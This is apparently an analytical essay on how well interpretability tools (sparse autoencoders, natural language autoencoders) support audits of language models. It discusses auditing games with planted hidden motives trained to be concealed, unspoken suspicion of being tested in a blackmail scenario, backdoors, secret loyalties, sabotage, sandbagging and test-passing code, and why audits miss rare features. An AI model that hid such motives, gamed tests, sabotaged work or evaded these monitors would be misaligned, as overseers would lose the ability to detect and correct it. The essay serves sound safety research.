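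The test results may also depend on the model. *SAEBench* compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with SAEs for the much smaller Pythia-160M. Reconstruction showed similar patterns in both models, but tests based on concepts such as professions showed very different ones. For example, Matryoshka SAEs lost their advantage on the bias test in the smaller model. That model probably represents such concepts less well, and a better tool can't reveal a concept that the model doesn't have.

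Published FVE scores would be hard to compare even if the models were equally capable, because the formulas, layers and texts differ. If the average published FVE rose from 0.4 to 0.7 over a few years, we would need to know how much of the increase came from better tools before calling it progress. The average could also stay the same while tools improved. For example, the Claude NLAs of 2026 have scores close to those of the Claude SAEs of 2024, but only the NLAs can write a sentence about a model's plan for the end of a rhyme.

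### Predicting what a model would do

A more direct test of understanding is whether an explanation helps someone predict what a model would do on a different input. If misleading parameter names caused Gemma-3-27B's coding error, changing the names should remove it. An explanation that supports no such prediction hasn't identified a cause, at least not in Northcott's sense. We can't tell from the FVE whether an explanation supports such predictions, because the FVE depends only on activations the model actually produced.

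Karvonen and colleagues used this test in their 2026 experiment with edited prompts, in which activation oracles, NLAs and SAEs all failed to improve predictions. Claude Opus 4.8 had to estimate the probability that an edit would change how often Gemma behaved in a certain way. An edit counted as a change if the frequency shifted by at least 50 percentage points, and as no change if it shifted by at most 15. The score is the chance that Claude gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen edit that changed the frequency than to one that didn't, so guessing would give 0.5. Claude scored 0.814 with only the transcript and between 0.808 and 0.812 with the tools.

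Claude took the NLA explanations into account, changing its answer in 16% of cases where the edit worked and 10% of cases where it didn't, mostly toward predicting that the edit would have no effect. As a result, its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% when the edit worked and rose from 74% to 81% when it didn't. When Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions instead, its score fell from 0.793 to 0.654 with the NLA.

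Individual cases show how an explanation can help or mislead. In one, Gemma had said that an odd expression in some code was there to prevent the compiler from optimizing it. The expression was really a by-product of a decompiler, a program that reconstructs source code from a finished program. Claude estimated how likely Gemma was to repeat the mistake if it saw the expression alone. The NLA's explanations kept mentioning optimization but never decompilers, which suggested a memorized association. Claude raised its estimate from 25% to 72%, and Gemma did repeat the mistake.

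In another case, Gemma looked up a Twitch channel called "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from a default setting of an unrelated tool. But "xqc" is also a famous streamer, and because the NLA's explanations mentioned famous streamers, Claude wrongly lowered its estimate of the probability that changing the default would matter from 56% to 32%. The explanations described something related to the name but not why Gemma used it.

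Predicting a model's response to an edited prompt has little practical value in itself, because anyone who can run the model can try the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues treat the task as a stand-in for questions that are harder to check, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested influenced a model. They barred the tools from changing activations, since this would come close to running the experiment, so the results don't cover methods that rely on such changes. A tool that fails this test could still be good at finding hidden goals, as the contests with planted goals suggest.

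Defenders of NLAs often say that NLAs are mainly useful for suggesting hypotheses, which researchers can then test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues examined four case studies from the original NLA paper, including one in which Claude answered an English prompt in Russian because of faulty training data. They gave two older Claude models a description of each behavior and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the cause the NLA had helped to find was among the first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. The researchers already knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier. Even so, the result suggests that auditors often need more help choosing between hypotheses than coming up with them.

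Predictions of a model's behavior can improve without reading its activations. Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models on tens of thousands of examples of how edited prompts had changed their own behavior. Both improved substantially on new cases and came close to Claude Opus 4.8. In a further experiment, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B learned to predict each other's behavior as well as their own, so there was no sign that they used special access to their internal states. A trained predictor can be as hard to understand as the model it predicts, so good predictions alone don't show understanding. Karvonen and colleagues therefore measure how much an explanation adds to what a reader could already predict from the transcript.

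Their experiment used one NLA for each model, so it can't show whether an NLA with a higher FVE would have helped more. The closest evidence is the lack of later improvement on Bazzani and Mossing's test with misleading hints, which also concerns what a model would have done with a different prompt. Repeating the experiment with edited prompts on successive versions of one NLA would show whether later versions also fail to improve on a wider range of behavior.

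## Whether a high score shows that an audit is complete

Auditors often look for things that a model represents only rarely. Suppose a model has a feature for opportunities to sabotage its developers, and this feature is active on one token in 100,000. Suppose also that whenever it is active, it is as large as a typical activation's entire deviation from the average, so it is very prominent at those tokens. If V is the variance of the activations, the feature contributes a squared length of V at one token in 100,000. Its share of the variance is therefore:

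(V / 100,000) / V = 0.00001, or 0.001%

A tool could reconstruct everything else perfectly, leave this feature out every time, and still have a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.99999.

Real tools leave far more room for such features. An FVE of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, as much as 30,000 of these features would account for. If they were a tenth as large, three million would fit, because a feature's share of the variance grows with the square of its size. Measuring the FVE more carefully wouldn't help much. In a random sample of 100,000 tokens, the feature has a 37% chance of never being active, and then the score can't depend on whether the tool can describe it.

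The calculation only shows that a tool could miss the feature with no noticeable effect on its score. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) with an FVE of 0.7 might still describe the feature correctly every time. Researchers can check whether a tool misses features by studying the unexplained variance or by testing the tool on something they know is there.

### Missing heritability

Geneticists have had some success in finding missing variance. They can estimate a trait's heritability by comparing relatives, or by checking whether unrelated people with more similar DNA markers also have more similar traits. The marker-based estimates were consistently lower than the family-based ones, and the gap became known as missing heritability. One possible reason was that the markers covered only common variants. Another was that interactions between genes, or relatives' shared homes, had made the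 family-based estimates too high.

Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, closed much of the gap with whole-genome sequences from 347,630 people in the UK Biobank. They used about 40 million variants, with frequencies as low as one in 10,000, and estimated how much of the variance in 34 traits and diseases these variants together account for. On average, the variants accounted for 88% of the family-based estimate of narrow-sense heritability. Variants with a frequency of at least 1% contributed 68 percentage points of this, and rarer ones contributed 20. For 15 traits, the sequence-based and family-based estimates did not differ significantly.

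The remaining 12% may come from even rarer variants, from parts of the genome missing from the standard reference sequence, or from family-based estimates that are still too high. The gap is much larger for some traits, such as the length of telomeres (the caps at the ends of chromosomes), for which the variants accounted for only 34% of the family-based estimate. All the participants had European ancestry. The team also selected traits that already showed some sign of rare-variant effects, so rare variants may contribute less, on average, to other traits.

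Accounting for heritability in this way is different from finding its causes. The individual variants that Wainschtein and colleagues linked to a trait explained, on average, 31% of the heritability from common variants and 11% of that from rare ones. The rest comes from variants whose combined effect is measurable but which nobody has identified individually.

The study also shows how little variance a strong cause can explain if it is rare. A short deletion in the gene ASGR1 raises the level of a blood enzyme by 1.43 standard deviations. It has a frequency of 0.8% and accounts for about 3% of the variance in that enzyme, more than any other variant did for any trait in the study. If its frequency were one in 100,000, it would account for only about 0.004% of the variance, even with the same effect on each carrier.

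Unlike geneticists, interpretability researchers can calculate the missing part, the error, directly. But geneticists knew where to look next, because they could sequence more of the genome and test the variants they found. The error is a list of thousands of numbers, and there are infinitely many ways to divide it into directions that might mean something.

### What the errors of sparse autoencoders contain

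Engels and colleagues found that about half of the error of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can be predicted from the activation. They studied published SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, fitting a linear formula to part of a set of about 247,000 activations and testing it on the rest. The formula explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the errors, depending on the SAE. The size of the error was easier to predict, with a linear formula explaining 70% to 95% of the variance in its squared length.

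If the SAEs' errors were random noise, they could not be predicted. Because they can be, Engels and colleagues infer that SAEs mostly fail to learn large regions of activation space. They also considered whether the errors were predictable only because SAE reconstructions tend to be about 10% too short. If that were the only problem, the error would be a small copy of the activation. But the predicted errors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the activations, so shrinkage can't fully explain them.

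Larger SAEs make smaller errors, but mostly on the same tokens. Engels and colleagues found that they could predict much of the variation in a larger SAE's errors by multiplying a small SAE's squared error at each token by a constant. An auditor who checks one SAE with a second, larger one is therefore likely to have trouble in the same places. If neither SAE reveals a problem, that is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong than the same result from tools that fail on different text.

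In the middle layers, the part of the error that the linear formula could not predict stayed about the same size as dictionaries grew, as long as the number of active entries was fixed. Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part of one SAE's error. The SAE for the unpredictable part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the predictable part, and its features were somewhat harder to describe. Engels and colleagues suspect that the unpredictable part contains fewer features that an SAE could still learn, which would mean that larger dictionaries alone will never remove it. This part still affects the model, because adding either part back to the reconstructions repaired the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size.

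Researchers can find where unexplained variance is large and how much of it is predictable. They have made less progress on what it means, because a formula that predicts an SAE's error is itself a table of millions of unlabeled numbers. Geneticists are in a somewhat similar position when they can account for a trait's heritability without knowing which variants are responsible.

Auditors could still list the tokens where a tool's error is largest and examine those by other means, since the error is easy to calculate at every token the tool has read. This would catch large failures. But if a hidden motive made up 1% of an activation's squared deviation from the average, the tool could miss it without anyone noticing, because errors of 20% or 30% are ordinary.

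### A contest with a planted motive

Researchers can test more directly what a tool misses by hiding something in a model and seeing whether auditors find it, which is called an auditing game. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive to do whatever it believed would score highly with its reward model, a program that grades a model's answers during training.

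Researchers had planted this motive in two stages. They first trained the model on synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. These included a preference for recipes with chocolate and an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

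The auditor, an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, did not know about the game. Depending on the experiment, it could talk to the model, search the model's training data, and use an SAE or an NLA. The agent won if its report went beyond noticing the chocolate and established that the model knew of these biases as a documented phenomenon.

Anthropic reports that agents without access to the training data won between 12% and 15% of the time with an NLA, and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the NLA over the response, and found explanations that described the behavior as a known bias of reward models. These explanations appeared most often at the token that marks the start of the model's turn.

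This result is encouraging because the NLA had trained only on generic text that didn't include the invented study, so its FVE on that text couldn't have depended much on whether it could describe the study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the NLA drew on knowledge already in the audited model. The NLA began as a copy of that model, so its starting weights had already been trained on the planted documents.

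An SAE has no such head start, since it learns its dictionary from scratch. In an earlier version of the game, agents succeeded with an SAE whose training text included the planted documents and failed with one whose training text did not. The SAE in the newer experiment also trained on generic text. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes but apparently none for the idea of reward-model bias, and it did not reliably help the agents in any setting. This dependence on training text is especially inconvenient in an audit, because an auditor who knew which documents to include would already know what to look for.

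The target model had a motive that lay behind dozens of odd habits, and even with an NLA, the agents failed at least 85% of the time. The NLA mainly helped them connect a habit to the motive and did not significantly increase the number of habits they found. It also gave no benefit when agents could search only the pretraining data, where the planted documents were, and where they often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. Agents that could search all the training data did worse, because they assumed the problem came from the later stages and mostly looked there.

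The NLA's success also depended on its reading a layer just before the middle of the model. NLAs that read a layer two-thirds of the way through did not mention the reward model, yet that is the usual depth. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used it in their main tests, and roughly the same depth for the NLAs they released for open models. They chose the earlier layer here because previous research had located a feature for reward-model bias there. Auditors of an unfamiliar model would have no such research to guide their choice of layer.

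### Unspoken suspicion of being tested

NLAs can also reveal things that nobody planted. Auditors worry that a model may recognize a safety test and behave better than it would in real use. Models sometimes mention this suspicion in their written reasoning, but they may also have it and leave it out. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer was about to shut it down and was having an affair, which gave it an opportunity for blackmail. In one transcript, it declined to blackmail him and never mentioned a test, but an NLA explanation included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

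To measure how often this happens, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and ran the NLA on them. A language model then judged whether each explanation referred to a test, and they counted a transcript as showing awareness if at least one of its 50 explanations did. The language model's judgments agreed with those of two researchers on 97% of 186 explanations.

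By this measure, the model showed awareness of being tested in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions in coding, although it never expressed suspicion in them. The figure was 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and less than 1% for ordinary conversations with users. Among 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using Claude for programming, two counted as showing awareness, and both were conversations about designing tests. The researchers took this 4% as a rough noise level. The NLA figure was above 5% for 10 of the 16 tests, and in seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a suspicion.

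Nobody can check these figures against what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to change the belief and see whether the figures changed too. In all six tests, adding a direction associated with being tested to the model's activations raised awareness, and subtracting it lowered awareness. Together with the effect of making test scenarios more realistic, this is good evidence that the explanations are related to a real difference inside the model, but it doesn't show how often the NLA misses that difference.

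The blackmail test suggests that the NLA can often miss awareness. It detected awareness less often than the model openly expressed it, so it missed suspicions that anyone could read in the transcript. One reason is that the NLA is run on only a small sample of tokens. A response can be thousands of tokens long, and the model may mention its suspicion in only one short passage. Suppose the suspicion is readable at 20 tokens out of 3,000. A random sample of 50 tokens has only about a 29% chance of including any of them.

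Reading more tokens would raise the chance of finding a relevant one but would also cause more false alarms. Suppose one explanation in a thousand wrongly mentions a test. With 50 explanations per transcript, about 5% of innocent transcripts would count as showing awareness. With 500, the chance of reading at least one of the 20 relevant tokens would rise to 97%, but about 39% of innocent transcripts would count too. Auditors would need a stricter rule, such as requiring several explanations to agree, but that would miss some brief suspicions.

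Sampling is only part of the problem. When the researchers looked at tokens right next to the passage where the model expressed its suspicion, the explanations there did not mention it either. The researchers don't know why, and they conclude that the measure is useful for comparing tests but not for estimating how often a model is suspicious.

### Layers, tokens and things that may not fit into words

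An FVE applies only to activations like those it was measured on, and an audit usually covers a small part of what a model computes. If each explanation is about 500 tokens long, explaining the activations at every token of a 3,000-token response would take about 1.5 million tokens for a single layer and about 54 million for all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B.

Bazzani and Mossing reduced the problem of layers by giving an NLA the activations from 28 layers of Qwen3-8B at once. This NLA revealed secret words better than a standard NLA and added concepts that were easier to read in earlier layers. But its reconstructor still rebuilt only the activation at layer 24, because rebuilding other layers brought no benefit. Its FVE therefore measures how well its explanations describe one layer, although they can draw on 27 others.

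They also tried to cover long transcripts with less compute by averaging the activations of neighboring tokens and explaining the average. This works better when the information is spread across many tokens. When Qwen3-8B made up a result because one of its tools was broken, signs in its activations that the result was false were about equally common throughout the made-up passage. Averaging made these signs easier to detect until the averaging window became longer than the passage. A secret word was mostly readable at the start of the model's turn, so every increase in the window made it harder to find. Averaging over 64 tokens shrinks a signal present at only one of them to a 64th of its size.

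Another option is to read fewer tokens but choose them well. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) generated 4.7 million explanations, one for every token in four collections of transcripts. Some transcripts contained hidden instructions meant to hijack the model, and in the others the model was lying or concealing a secret word. In three of the collections, only about 1% to 30% of the explanations were related to the threat.

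For one collection of hijacking attempts, reading a random 5% of the tokens found at least one relevant explanation in 76% as many transcripts as reading every token. For the secret words, the figure was 59%. Torrielli and colleagues did much better with a simple formula that scores tokens by their place in the conversation, such as whether they belong to the user's message or to the markers before the model's reply. Choosing 5% of the tokens this way kept at least 96% of the success rate of reading every token in three collections, and 81% for the lies, where the evidence was more scattered.

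These results are encouraging for auditors who know what they are looking for. But Torrielli and colleagues fitted the formula to explanations that a language model had already labeled as relevant to each threat, and nobody has such labels for an unknown threat. The percentages also treat the result of reading every token as 100%, so they don't count anything that is missing from all the explanations.

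Some information may be missing from all of an NLA's explanations because the NLA can't put it into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, which is a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. A model may be unable to describe its own trigger even when other methods can detect it in the activations. An NLA is a copy of the model, so it might have the same limitation. The researchers call this concern speculative and say it has not been an obstacle in their audits so far. That is only mildly reassuring, because auditors would not normally notice such an obstacle unless another method found what the NLA had missed.

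### What finding nothing is worth

When an audit finds nothing, the important quantity is the detection rate, the probability that the audit would have found a problem if there was one. Suppose auditors initially think there is a probability p that a model has a hidden goal, and their audit has a detection rate of d. If the audit never raises a false alarm, then after it finds nothing:

probability of a hidden goal = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

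With p at 10%, the results are as follows:

| Detection rate | Probability of a hidden goal after finding nothing |
|---|---|
| 3% | 9.7% |
| 13% | 8.8% |
| 58% | 4.5% |
| 95% | 0.6% |

A single run with the same win rate as the NLA agents in Anthropic's contest would barely change the auditors' minds. This formula does not include the FVE, and there is no known way to calculate the detection rate, d, from the FVE. An NLA with an FVE of 0.8 could have a detection rate of 5% for one kind of problem and 95% for another.

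Repeating an audit can raise the detection rate. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an earlier agent won the same contest 13% of the time on its own, and that running many such agents in parallel and combining their findings raised this to 42%. If each run had an independent 13% chance of success, at least one of ten runs would succeed 75% of the time. But repeated runs are rarely independent. If the NLA reads a layer where the motive isn't readable, every run will miss it for the same reason, and a hundred failures are not much more informative than one.

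### Detection rates from planted behaviors

Auditors can measure their detection rate on problems that someone else has planted, but not on real problems they haven't found. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. They also trained the models not to confess. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

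With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without reading any activations. It used another language model to write many different text openings, which the target model then continued. SAEs helped little on any type of model. The tools did not include NLAs, so these results don't show how useful NLAs would be. They do show that a tool for reading activations has to be judged against methods that need fewer resources.

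Sheshadri and colleagues also found that some tools produced useful evidence in separate tests but did not help the agent. Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool, and sometimes it couldn't tell the useful output from noise or draw the right conclusion from it. A detection rate therefore has to be measured on a complete audit, including the person or program that interprets the tool's output. An FVE is even further from measuring a complete audit, since it doesn't involve anyone or anything interpreting the output.

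Like heritability, a detection rate depends on the population it is measured in, here the set of planted behaviors. Using conversation alone, the agent recognized an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs but a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64. The rate also depended on how the behavior was planted. When the models had learned a behavior from documents describing it, the best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time. The tool helped much less when they had learned from examples of the behavior, and hardly at all when they had also received the stronger training against confessing. Averaging over a different mix of models would therefore give a different detection rate for the same tool.

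The number of planted cases also limits what auditors can conclude. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's auditing methods on three models that researchers had trained to sabotage the company. A human working with an automated agent identified all three and did not flag two harmless models. But an auditor with a true detection rate of only 37% would still catch all three one time in 20. The researchers had also not trained the saboteurs to conceal their behavior, so they limit their conclusion to models that sabotage Anthropic overtly.

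Audits also need models without the planted behavior, to measure how often a tool reports something that isn't there. When Torrielli and colleagues applied NLAs to models that were concealing a word, the explanations contained the right word at 14% to 27% of tokens. On identical text, they contained another model's word at no more than 2.8% of tokens, so the right word was not simply a guess from the prompt. But false positives are much more common for some words. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested NLAs on the difference between a model's activations before and after it learned a secret word. For Qwen2.5-7B, "book" appeared in 40% of the results for models with a different secret. Counting only how often the tool found "book" when it was the secret would therefore greatly overestimate how well the tool works.

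Planted facts can also help explain a failure. In Dingeto's artificial stories, the researcher knew which facts the model had already read at each point and which of them had faded from its activations. If an explanation omits a fact that is still in the activations, the error is the NLA's. If the fact has faded, even a perfect NLA would omit it, and the auditor should read an earlier token or a different layer.

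The weakness of all these tests is that real problems may not resemble planted ones. Auditors usually know at least what kind of problem a test contains. *NLA verbalizations on AuditBench Llama 70B* describes an informal experiment that used a classifier trained on the full list of AuditBench behaviors, and notes that nobody would have such a list in a real audit. A planted behavior may also leave stronger traces than one that emerges gradually in ordinary training.

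An average detection rate can also hide failures on the behaviors that matter most. Another of Anthropic's agents, which holds hundreds of conversations with a model to look for worrying behavior, found seven of ten planted behaviors. A commenter on *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out that the agents missed two of the more dangerous ones, which were deliberately doing poor work on research and writing code that passes its tests without solving the problem. If auditors fear these behaviors most, they should plant several versions of them, make some as rare as they would expect in a real model, and report a separate detection rate for each.
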